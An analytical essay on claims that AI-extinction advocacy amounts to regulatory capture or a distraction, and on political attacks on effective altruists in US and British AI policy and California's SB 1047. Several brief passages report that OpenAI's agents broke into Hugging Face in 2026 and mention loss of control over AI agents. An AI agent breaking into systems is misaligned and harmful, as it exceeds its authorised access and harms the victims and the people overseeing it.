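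Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, relied on the threshold in his reply to the critics. He wrote that rules for the most advanced models would impose costs specifically on companies with vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In his view, start-ups and independent researchers would benefit because they build less dangerous systems and would be exempt. Raji in effect disagreed, saying that "there will only be a subset of companies positioned to accommodate a licensing regime." Venkatasubramanian also thought that limits on who may work on "risky" AI would give the current leaders an advantage.

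They were partly talking about different rules. Levine's argument holds for a reporting duty that applies only to the largest models, like the one in Biden's executive order. It is weaker for a licence, because officials can refuse or delay one. A six-month wait may ruin a start-up that has enough money for only a year, while a large company can keep selling its existing products. An exemption also does not protect a start-up that builds on a larger developer's published weights if that developer stops publishing them.

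For companies that want to build the most advanced models, however, the cost of compliance may matter little. An economist at an American think tank said the worry about barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs." The $10 million in the example is 1% of the cost of one such run, and the price of chips excludes far more competitors than any safety report would.

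### What the companies asked for

The economist was one of 17 experts whom Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. The group consisted of two current or former congressional staff, five researchers, six people at American advocacy groups, think tanks and foundations, and four policy specialists in Europe. The researchers did not approach anyone who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Each expert looked at a list of ways companies can influence policy and said which ones mattered.

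Most of the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or no rules. Only three discussed using regulation to affect competition, which is the kind of capture Andreessen described. One of them doubted that companies were seeking such regulation yet, because their products were not yet commercially successful. Most of the experts did not think that American policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, although many worried about how much influence the industry had.

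The interviewees described far more lobbying against rules than for them. A congressional staffer said that trade associations generally opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues added that many companies supported regulation in public but were much less supportive in private. According to a count they cited, industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023.

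The study should be read with caution because it rests on only seventeen interviews, with experts who were not chosen at random. RAND funded it with gifts from its supporters, who included Open Philanthropy. RAND is also at the centre of the controversy, so the study's finding that the danger lies in weak regulation will not convince anyone who already distrusts RAND. The experts were also judging a country with hardly any AI rules, so companies had little to capture.

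Birhane, Angius and colleagues are severe critics of the large AI companies and have no stake in defending RAND, but their 2026 paper, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, agrees with RAND's main finding. They coded 100 news articles, 75 of them Reuters stories from the periods around three international AI summits, for signs of capture and the arguments used to justify it. Such arguments appeared in 49 articles. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15). None of the eleven types of argument they identified was about extinction or catastrophe.

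The study does not measure how often capture happens, as Birhane and colleagues acknowledge. The two people coding each article initially agreed completely on only 21 of the 100 and settled the rest by discussion. The categories are also better suited to companies that resist rules than to companies that ask for them. A company that exaggerated the danger of its own product might be coded under "hyping technologies" and not among the arguments. Even so, critics looking for corporate manipulation found companies complaining about burdens much more than asking for protection.

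Opponents of regulation have doubted the charge too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator, yet concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep out competitors. The greater risk, it argues, is that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies would press a regulator to protect their jobs from AI. That would also be regulatory capture, but it would not benefit AI companies.

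The companies' public record on regulatory capture is mixed. Sam Altman and Anthropic's Jack Clark disagreed in public about licences, which would be unlikely if the companies had jointly planned to use fear of AI to obtain them. By 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was funding the same industry-friendly political committee as Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen had warned about AI "bootleggers", companies that call for regulation in order to profit from it.

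Small companies can capture policy too. Two of Wei's experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who became involved with the start-up Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from parts of the EU's AI Act. Another said that companies had tried to weaken the Act with a broad open-source exemption and a higher computing threshold. Companies will therefore also lobby over exemptions that protect new competitors, like the one in the table.

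The best evidence for capture concerns companies that write their own rules before regulation arrives. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to adopt their existing practices, because this costs them little and forces competitors to follow. Other experts said that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the voluntary commitments announced at the White House were setting the agenda for regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains the pattern more generally by arguing that officials who know they lack expertise turn to dominant companies for it, and those companies have their own interests at stake. The same problem affects rules on fairness and privacy, so the ethics researchers' proposals are vulnerable as well.

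### Whether the public lost

Wei and colleagues define capture as an outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. The AI safety field's warnings helped to put licensing on the agenda, but Congress had not passed it by the end of 2024, so the push for licensing had not led to capture in this sense. Biden's order had imposed only a reporting rule on very few developers, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

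Finding out who profits would not have been enough to judge a licensing law. Drug approval is expensive and favours large manufacturers, and most people still accept it because untested medicines can kill. Some loss of competition may likewise be worth accepting if the danger from advanced AI is serious and a licence would reduce it, but even a small loss is a waste if the danger is imaginary. Critics and supporters of licensing therefore have to argue about the risk and about whether the rule would work.

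People also used the word "capture" for a movement's influence on policy. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, published in March 2024, described effective altruists as "new age ideologues" with growing power over policy. "Doomer" is a hostile label for people who warn that AI could cause extinction. When the co-author of a report for the State Department denied being an effective altruist, the article pointed to his years on the forum LessWrong. Those years are fair evidence of his beliefs, but not of whether his recommendations were sound.

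Wei's interviews cannot settle this version of the charge, because they covered only corporate influence. *Law Proofing the Future* quotes a broad definition of capture as any process by which special interests affect what the state does. RAND's drafts for the executive order would meet that definition, but so would nearly all successful advocacy, including Venkatasubramanian's own Blueprint. The narrower definition would require evidence that RAND's drafts harmed the public, and the order's critics mostly showed where the drafts came from.

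Accusations of regulatory capture can serve the accuser's interests. Wei and colleagues questioned whether some accusations from corporate actors were sincere, and included Andreessen's manifesto among their examples. They also cited research on Boston, where claims of capture helped justify deregulating taxis and ride-hailing. Andreessen's argument still deserves an answer, but his firm stood to gain from lighter rules, just as OpenAI might have gained from licensing.

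### People who resigned

In 2026, resignations at AI companies over the risk provided a new argument against the charge. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google, where his team was working on chips to make AI faster and cheaper, because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned shortly before, and his warning had spread widely. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the Substack newsletter thezvi and has long warned about extinction from AI, argued that these resignations count against the claim that the warnings are marketing or regulatory capture. If companies wanted to spread such fears, he wrote, they would not discourage their staff from discussing them, and worried employees would not feel they had to resign to speak.

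The resignations are good evidence that the employees are sincere, because people rarely give up a well-paid job for their employer's marketing. But the Baptists in Yandle's theory are sincere too, so the employees' sincerity does not refute it. The other half of Mowshowitz's argument is more relevant to the companies, because if they restrict what staff say about extinction, they are not trying to create as much fear as possible. They could still want a limited amount, enough to justify rules they can accept but not enough to make the public demand that they stop.

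That suspicion is still common. *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (Greenwood, 2026) compares the AI companies to drone makers who propose to band together in "something that looks like a regulatory cartel", overseen by friends who go to the same parties. The comparison is satirical, but the concern about competition is real, because companies that agree to slow down together are agreeing to limit output, as a cartel does. Whether such an agreement protects the public depends on who can inspect it and who can end it, and an overseer who depends on the companies socially or financially would be a poor choice.

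### Distraction in people's minds

The distraction charge reached its widest audience in June 2023, when the journal Nature published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes it and asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk, and about the connections between them. This reply is reasonable in principle, but concern about one kind of risk could still crowd out concern about the other in practice. Whether it does is an empirical question.

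Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction charge in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants saw five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the subject varied. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how large their impact would be.

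The table gives the average change in ratings among people who read about existential risk.

| Rating | Study 1: 3,000 Americans, February 2024 | Study 2: 3,000 Americans and Britons, May 2024 | Study 3: 4,800 Americans, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12, not significant after correction |
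| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | Not reported | −0.42, borderline after correction | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | Not reported | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |

The correction matters because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests some will look positive by chance. Only the result on impact in Study 2 supports the distraction charge, but it narrowly missed the usual standard of significance after correction, and the larger Study 3 did not replicate it. In Study 1, headlines about extinction made people slightly more worried about immediate harms. Across Study 3, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

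Defenders of the AI safety field sometimes read too much into this. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on LessWrong, concludes from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true." Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. People in the experiments could rate both dangers highly without giving anything up, whereas a senator's staff have to choose which bill to write. Reading a few headlines once is also a weak substitute for a year of news coverage.

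The experiments are therefore evidence against distraction in individuals, but they leave other questions open. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists several, including funding, expertise, regulatory attention and how institutions set their agendas. It discusses the experiments alongside work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

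Extinction talk was also a poor way to capture public attention, if that was its purpose. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and reported that public concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They wrote that appeals to extinction had not produced sustained mobilisation. Their purpose was to advise campaigners, but the finding fits Hoes and Gilardi's observation that most people already worried more about the present.

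Some versions of the charge rest on the claim that there is no evidence for extinction risk. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argued that none of the phenomena such a catastrophe would require, including strategic misbehaviour by AI systems, had appeared. That argument is weaker now. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and senators held a hearing on rogue AI that autumn. The break-in does not show that extinction is likely, but it does make loss of control over AI agents a present harm as well as a future one.

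### Distraction in government

Venkatasubramanian gave the most plausible account of how distraction might work. He thought Congress could focus on technology only briefly, and asked, "And if you only have one shot, what do you do?" RAND's spokesman answered that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. That is true of analysts, but Venkatasubramanian was worried about Congress, which has far less time.

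Some of what companies told officials supports the ethics researchers. One of these researchers complained to Wei and colleagues that an outsized focus on text and image generators let the use of AI in policing, surveillance and warfare go ignored, and that developers treated such uses as nothing to do with them. Here companies did steer attention away from present harms, but mainly by talking about particular products rather than extinction.

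The distraction argument could serve companies too. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned that speculative predictions could crowd out nearer problems. He may have believed it, as the ethics researchers certainly did, but the view also suited Meta's interests. The company publishes the weights of many of its models, and licensing might have stopped it from publishing its most advanced ones.

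Government decisions in late 2023 give mixed evidence of distraction. Besides its reporting rule, Biden's executive order directed agencies to act on discrimination, fraud, privacy and the effects of AI on workers. The Bletchley summit focused much more on catastrophic risks. Three of its four discussions of risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances in capability or loss of control, and the fourth covered effects on society such as threats to democracy and civil rights. The British organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with bias and misinformation.

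Funding for work on present harms did not disappear either. On the summit's first day, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for AI projects in the public interest. Nobody can say how much more money ethics researchers would have received if the news had not covered extinction risk, since ChatGPT raised interest in every kind of AI risk at once. Raji took part in the Senate's first AI Insight Forum, so critics of the extinction argument had some access to the lawmakers they hoped to persuade.

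Congress passed neither a licensing law nor a general law against biased or intrusive AI in 2023 or 2024. It later addressed a specific harm that AI was already causing with the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025 and makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

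## Did the attacks close doors in government?

Commentators attacked effective altruism in Washington far more often than officials acted against it. The Federalist's *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation*, for example, described one government appointment in 2024 as part of an "infiltration of hardcore Effective Altruism ideologues". Such an article can embarrass an agency, but only officials can refuse a grant, withdraw a job offer or cut a budget. In 2023 and 2024 the officials who took up the subject mostly asked questions. The clearest losses came in 2025 and 2026, and officials gave reasons other than effective altruism.

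### The House letter on research grants

The science committee of the House of Representatives took the first official action, with both parties taking part. President Biden had assigned the new US AI Safety Institute to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that was short of money and needed outside researchers. On 2 November 2023, NIST staff told the committee's staff that the agency intended to give AI safety grants to two outside groups. A spokeswoman for Frank Lucas, the committee's Republican chairman, said there had been no apparent competition or public notice. NIST did not mention the grants at a public session on 17 November or in a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December.

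Three days after that briefing, Lucas, the senior Democrat Zoe Lofgren and four subcommittee leaders wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023). They criticised the agency for its secrecy and wanted it to hold AI safety grantees to the same scientific standards as other recipients of federal research money. They complained that AI safety groups "hide behind secrecy" and fail to give evidence for their claims.

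The lawmakers did not name the two groups. According to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, an AI researcher and a policy specialist at a large technology company, both anonymous, said that one was RAND. The letter's footnotes give this some support, since they cite a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as a worrying example of work without academic peer review. But Lucas's spokeswoman would not confirm the claim about RAND, and RAND did not answer questions.

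The same two people said the committee was worried about RAND's Open Philanthropy funding and growing interest in existential risk. The policy specialist's employer may have had its own reasons to dislike RAND's proposals. In the letter itself, the lawmakers complained about procedure and evidence, complaints that would have been fair about any grantee.

NIST replied that it was looking at a competitive process and that "no determinations have been made." Ten weeks after the letter, three of its six signers joined three other members in asking for an extra $10 million for the safety institute (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024). They evidently wanted the institute to exist and to spend its money more openly. If RAND was one of the two groups, it faced a delay, because it lost the chance of a grant without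 competition but could still apply for one.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

Paul Christiano was an easier target than RAND. He had run the OpenAI team that worked on making language models do what people want. He had old ties to Open Philanthropy and Holden Karnofsky, and the Alignment Research Center, which he founded, had taken FTX money.

In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had personally chosen Christiano for a senior post at the safety institute. Employees were reportedly outraged, and some had threatened to resign. They feared his association with effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity.

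The VentureBeat story relied on two anonymous people described as having direct knowledge of the situation. That description does not establish whether either of them worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to leave. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, which quoted a later news article, treated the staff opposition as rumour and called the VentureBeat report controversial. Some staff may well have been angry, but their number is unknown.

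Critics concentrated on Christiano's estimate of the danger. A social media post reproduced by The Daily Beast put it at a 50% chance of doom once AI systems reach human level. The Federalist left out the condition and wrote that he believed in a "50/50" chance that AI would cause human extinction. Either version raises a reasonable concern, because the institute's job is to measure how dangerous models are, and someone who already expects great danger might design tests that tend to find it. Publishing the tests so that others can repeat them is a better protection than hiring only people without opinions, since few experts have no opinion on the subject.

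Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended Christiano, telling VentureBeat that the executive order required the institute to study chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for this work.

The attacks did not keep Paul Christiano out of government. In April 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed him Head of AI Safety at the U.S. AI Safety Institute, according to the department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. He still held that post in July 2026, a year and a half into President Trump's second term, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, but who holds a government job is easy to verify.

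### Senator Cruz's letters

Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, went further than anyone else in Congress. In 2024 he wrote to four agencies, to RAND and to the attorney general.

| Recipient | What Cruz asked for | Deadline | Effective altruism in the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission, Commerce Department, National Science Foundation and Transportation Department, July | For the science foundation: names, duties and agreements of staff on loan from outside bodies, and numbers of employees hired for AI work or moved to it | 15 July | Calls Dustin Moskovitz a leader of the movement and says he pays fellows' salaries |
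| RAND, 13 September | RAND's part in the executive order; staff who advised the government or took pay from other organisations; federal money for work on misinformation or AI; a list of meetings | 27 September | Calls Tasha McCauley an advocate of it |
| Attorney General Merrick Garland, 21 November | Any registration of the Centre for the Governance of AI as a foreign agent, and its correspondence with the Justice Department | 12 December | Not mentioned |

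Axios' *Scoop* (2024), which first reported Cruz's letters to the agencies, noted that the White House had boasted of completing more than 100 actions under the executive order. But it had hired only 150 people for AI roles, and Cruz suspected that staff borrowed under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act had done much of the work. He observed that agencies do not have to report these loans to the government's personnel office. Asking for a list was a sensible way to fill that gap.

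Cruz's evidence that outsiders were steering policy was weaker. His letter to the science foundation, on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, relies on a New York Post article for Moskovitz's role. Cruz added in a footnote that Christiano had worked at OpenAI, then concluded that large AI companies were shaping policy from the inside. But the two donors he had named, Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, were private philanthropists by then. The science foundation was also asking for money for 1,630 staff on loan, far more than AI policy could have needed, so the scheme was mostly for other work. The committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, presented the inquiry as an investigation of technology companies.

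The letter to RAND contained better evidence of overlap. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, sat on the board of the Horizon Institute, which placed fellows at RAND and elsewhere. McCauley, who had just lost her seat on OpenAI's board, held an adjunct post at RAND. But Cruz was plainly wrong to call Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", since its money came mainly from Moskovitz and his wife.

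Effective altruism was a small part of Cruz's complaint. He mainly argued that the people writing AI rules had earlier helped the Biden administration censor social media, and he cited RAND's research on misinformation, some of it for the Department of Homeland Security. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) summarises his five questions to RAND, nearly all of which he could have asked even if Open Philanthropy had never funded it.

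Cruz asked for an inquiry into the Centre for the Governance of AI, the British policy group. The Senate Commerce Committee's press release *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) says he requested that the Justice Department investigate whether foreign organisations had failed to register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The act requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to register and disclose that work. Cruz's letter was more limited than the press release. In it he argued that the centre should register, but his numbered requests were only for documents to help his own investigation.

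Cruz's list of the centre's activities was accurate enough to support a case. The centre had commented on proposed federal policies, spoken at one of Chuck Schumer's AI Insight Forums and lobbied in Washington, and it was about to host a conference in San Francisco with the British safety institute. But Cruz called the centre the "principal" of a foreign agent and concluded that it must register, although the passage of the law he quoted requires the agent to register. He also described its concerns as "left-wing social policy" because its website mentioned unemployment and inequality, which hardly matched the view of the centre as a hub of effective altruism.

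Cruz could not force anyone to answer, because his party was in the Senate minority and a minority member cannot issue a subpoena alone. The Justice Department's deadline fell less than six weeks before Garland left office. In January 2025 Cruz became the committee's chairman and President Trump revoked the executive order, as Republicans had promised before Cruz wrote to RAND. As chairman, Cruz sent a similar demand to the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection non-profit, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* accused the group of promoting "left-wing AI laws". He was still pursuing people who wanted to regulate AI, only some of whom were effective altruists.

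The fellowships continued despite Cruz's attacks, and Republican offices were still taking Horizon's fellows in 2025. An official may have turned down a fellow after reading his letters, and nobody would know. Neither RAND nor the centre lost any right to advise the government because of what he wrote about them.

### The American institute under Trump

The safety institute nearly lost much of its staff in February 2025, when the new administration planned to dismiss recent hires across the government. Most of the institute's employees were still on probation and so were easy to dismiss (Fortune, 2025). The same was true of the NIST staff who handed out semiconductor subsidies, which suggests that the cuts were based on length of service, not views about AI.

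On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He justified the change by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (MeriTalk, *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*). Cruz had made the same objection the year before. Lutnick did not cite ties to effective altruism as a reason.

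According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), the centre's new mission was mainly to study "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", look for foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems, and represent American interests against burdensome regulation abroad. The word "demonstrable" could be a rebuke to people who worry about extinction, and loss of control over AI is not among Lutnick's examples. But the AI safety field had studied all three of his examples for years, and two of them are close to the work for which Kaushik had recommended Christiano. The field therefore kept much of the institute's work, though it lost the name and part of the agenda.

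A clearer exclusion came in April 2026, when the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after the department hired him to lead the centre. Transformer reported that observers attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over the use of its models. Burns's link to Anthropic, which seems to have contributed to his removal, is not quite the same as a tie to effective altruism. But Anthropic's critics rarely separate the two, and an expert with a similar career would reasonably conclude that it could count against them.

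Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term. He resigned after three months, and Financial Express's *Who is Arvind Raman?* reported that the Commerce Department gave no reason. The centre had no permanent head after that. In May 2026 the Commerce Department took down a web page about its testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models.

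By November the centre had yet another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) quoted two anonymous former officials who said the centre's staff now had to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared politics would influence its findings, while others thought closeness to the president might bring it more money.

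Senior Trump administration officials began attacking effective altruism by name in September 2026, as Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. That was fifteen months after the renaming and five months after Burns's removal. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism," according to Forlini. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called the movement's ideology "dangerous", and within weeks he had a part in Trump's new Super Intelligence Force. The hostility could be older than these statements, but the officials who made the decisions on the renaming and the removal did not justify them by attacking effective altruism.

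Congress meanwhile moved towards making the centre permanent. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would write it into law and give it $20 million a year, twice its usual budget (Tech Policy Press, *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*). The sponsor was Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had signed the letter of December 2023, and Lofgren said she would have supported five times as much. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Trump's science adviser agreed the centre needed more resources.

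So three of the six people who had questioned the institute's first grants were helping to secure its future, and there was no sign that its staff's connections troubled them. The door to the institute is still open, but its influence has shrunk because no company or agency has to act on its findings. When the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models in 2026, Transformer found that the people who made the decision had given little weight to the centre's tests.

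### The British institute

Ministers in London faced the same accusation before officials in Washington did. In September 2023, Politico reported on effective altruists' influence over Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's AI plans, a month before its investigation of Open Philanthropy's network. Sunak's government had created the Frontier AI Taskforce, which recruited researchers from the AI safety field and put Christiano on its advisory board. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute.

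Sunak's Conservatives lost power in July 2024. The Labour government kept the institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with more emphasis on crime and national security. Both countries dropped "safety" from their institutes' names within four months of each other, but the British institute kept growing.

Transformer reports that the British body has almost six times the funding of the American centre and more than three times its staff, while the Associated Press puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one. The figures differ because Transformer adds $5 million borrowed from a government technology fund to the $10 million the American centre receives from Congress each year. Both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

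The safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre, though the American centre may have reported its findings to the companies privately. Neither body has regulatory powers, but the British institute's staff have unusual access to government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. She previously helped to found the Centre for the Governance of AI, the group that Cruz wanted to register as a foreign agent.

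In Britain, AI safety's access to government grew despite the attacks, and the people who got in had the connections that Politico had written about. Such an accusation evidently excludes people only if politicians with power choose to act on it, and neither governing party did.

### Licences for evaluators

A more specific threat appeared in 2026, in proposals to license the organisations that test AI models. In June, Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the bill would require large developers to hire an "independent verification organization", licensed by the head of the American centre, to audit them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives the sponsors' account of the draft.

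In July they introduced a revised proposal, the FRONTIER Act. Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom (2026) had promoted the idea, praised it as a competitive market of verifiers whose licences the government could revoke.

On 18 November 2026, ethanelasky (2026) reported on LessWrong, in *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, what people involved in drafting legislation had told him about who might qualify as a licensed evaluator. Under some versions, an evaluator would have to be a for-profit company, could not hire people who had recently left a leading AI company, and could not take money from funders with ties to one. He thought the last condition might exclude everyone who receives grants from Coefficient Giving, because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. He named METR, a non-profit that had investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, as one of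 the groups at risk.

This is one person's account of conversations at a Washington event whose rules prevented him from naming anyone. He shared no draft and did not say which of several bills contained the language. It could plausibly be the FRONTIER Act, but public descriptions of that bill do not confirm his account. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter by amuse on X, two of the bill's sections cover evaluators' conflicts of interest and licences, and only developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of recent AI spending would have to retain a licensed evaluator. A section on conflicts of interest could include a ban on lab-linked money, but it could also contain many other rules. Congress had not passed the bill, so any such ban had not taken effect.

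If the account is right, the conditions would make a donor's investments a legal bar to official work, which the letters of 2024 did not do. Some of the reasoning behind the conditions is sound. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California assembly member behind two new state laws on AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio (*'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026) that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess, which can create a conflict of interest. Other industries commonly address this with a waiting period for people who move between the two sides.

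The for-profit condition is much harder to defend as a protection against conflicts of interest. A company that sells audits needs the AI developers to hire it again, so it has a stronger reason to please them than a charity with other income does. According to ethanelasky, the people who described the conditions to him argued that an evaluator backed by Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, would be better than METR. Whether or not that was the purpose, a law that combined the two conditions would remove the non-profits from a market that new companies hope to enter.

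The objection to Moskovitz's money is stronger than its critics admit. He gave his Anthropic stake to his charity, so he no longer profits from it personally. But unless the charity has sold the stake, it gains when Anthropic does well, and an evaluator that depends on grants from the same donor may have to judge OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Congress could require evaluators to disclose their donors and bar them from evaluating competitors of companies in which those donors hold shares. That would address the conflict of interest without excluding every group that Coefficient Giving has funded.

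## How did the effective altruism label figure in the fight over California's SB 1047?

Critics in Washington mostly attacked effective altruists for advising on rules that other people wrote. In California they had a more direct target, because the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety was an official sponsor of SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Opponents attacked the bill's links to effective altruism in articles and on social media, but in their main letters to Wiener they argued about cost, liability and open models. Newsom's reasons for the veto did not involve the sponsors.

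### What the bill required

The bill applied only to very large models. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer had duties if it trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned (further trained) someone else's covered model took on the same duties only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. The 10²⁶ threshold was about ten times the computing used to train any model that existed in June 2024, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

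Developers of these models had three sets of duties:

- **Before training:** protect the model from theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol, with redactions where necessary.
- **Before release:** test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and keep it off the market if the risk was unreasonable.
- **Every year:** hire an outside auditor from 2026, and send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance. Developers also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

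Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes committed by a model acting with little human oversight. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation.

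The bill also protected whistleblowers and proposed a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and start-ups. It required developers to judge the risk themselves and held them accountable for that judgement later, rather than creating a licensing system. This made it milder than the proposals RAND's Jeff Alstott had taken to Congress the year before.

### The sponsors and the charge

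In California an outside group can sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to draft it and campaigning for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive economic group. The last of these came up with CalCompute, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular among rationalists. The blog's account of the campaign relies on anonymous supporters of the bill.

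The Center for AI Safety's role was the easiest to attack. Open Philanthropy had given the centre about $10 million. Its policy counsel told Pirate Wires (2024), a news site on technology and politics, that the centre had set up its lobbying arm partly because Wiener contacted it. Wiener had also been attending discussion evenings on AI in San Francisco. He sought out the centre, which does not fit well with the idea that effective altruists captured him, but they plainly did much to shape his bill.

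The policy writer Dean Ball made the fullest version of the charge in August 2024, in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*. He wrote that the centre had drafted the bill "in all but name" and that almost everyone relevant outside effective altruism opposed it. He also traced Wiener's ties to the movement to housing policy. Open Philanthropy had been the first institutional funder of the campaign to build more homes, which Wiener championed, and had given $500,000 to a group that later sponsored one of his housing bills.

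The housing link is weak evidence, because the money went to a housing group and not to Wiener, and a shared view on zoning is little guide to his view of AI. Ball also overstated the bill's isolation, since two of its three sponsors were not effective altruist organisations. His better point was that Wiener had relied on one community for technical advice, while the US Senate had heard from more than 150 people at its AI forums. Surprisingly, he did not mention the centre's money from FTX.

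Others made the charge more briefly. Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* that Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, had responded to a list of the bill's EA-affiliated supporters with "EA just doing EA things." The newsletter From the New World attacked the "unscientific Doomer billionaires" who paid the Center for AI Safety's salaries. Its writer claimed to be saying openly what a more careful critic had only implied.

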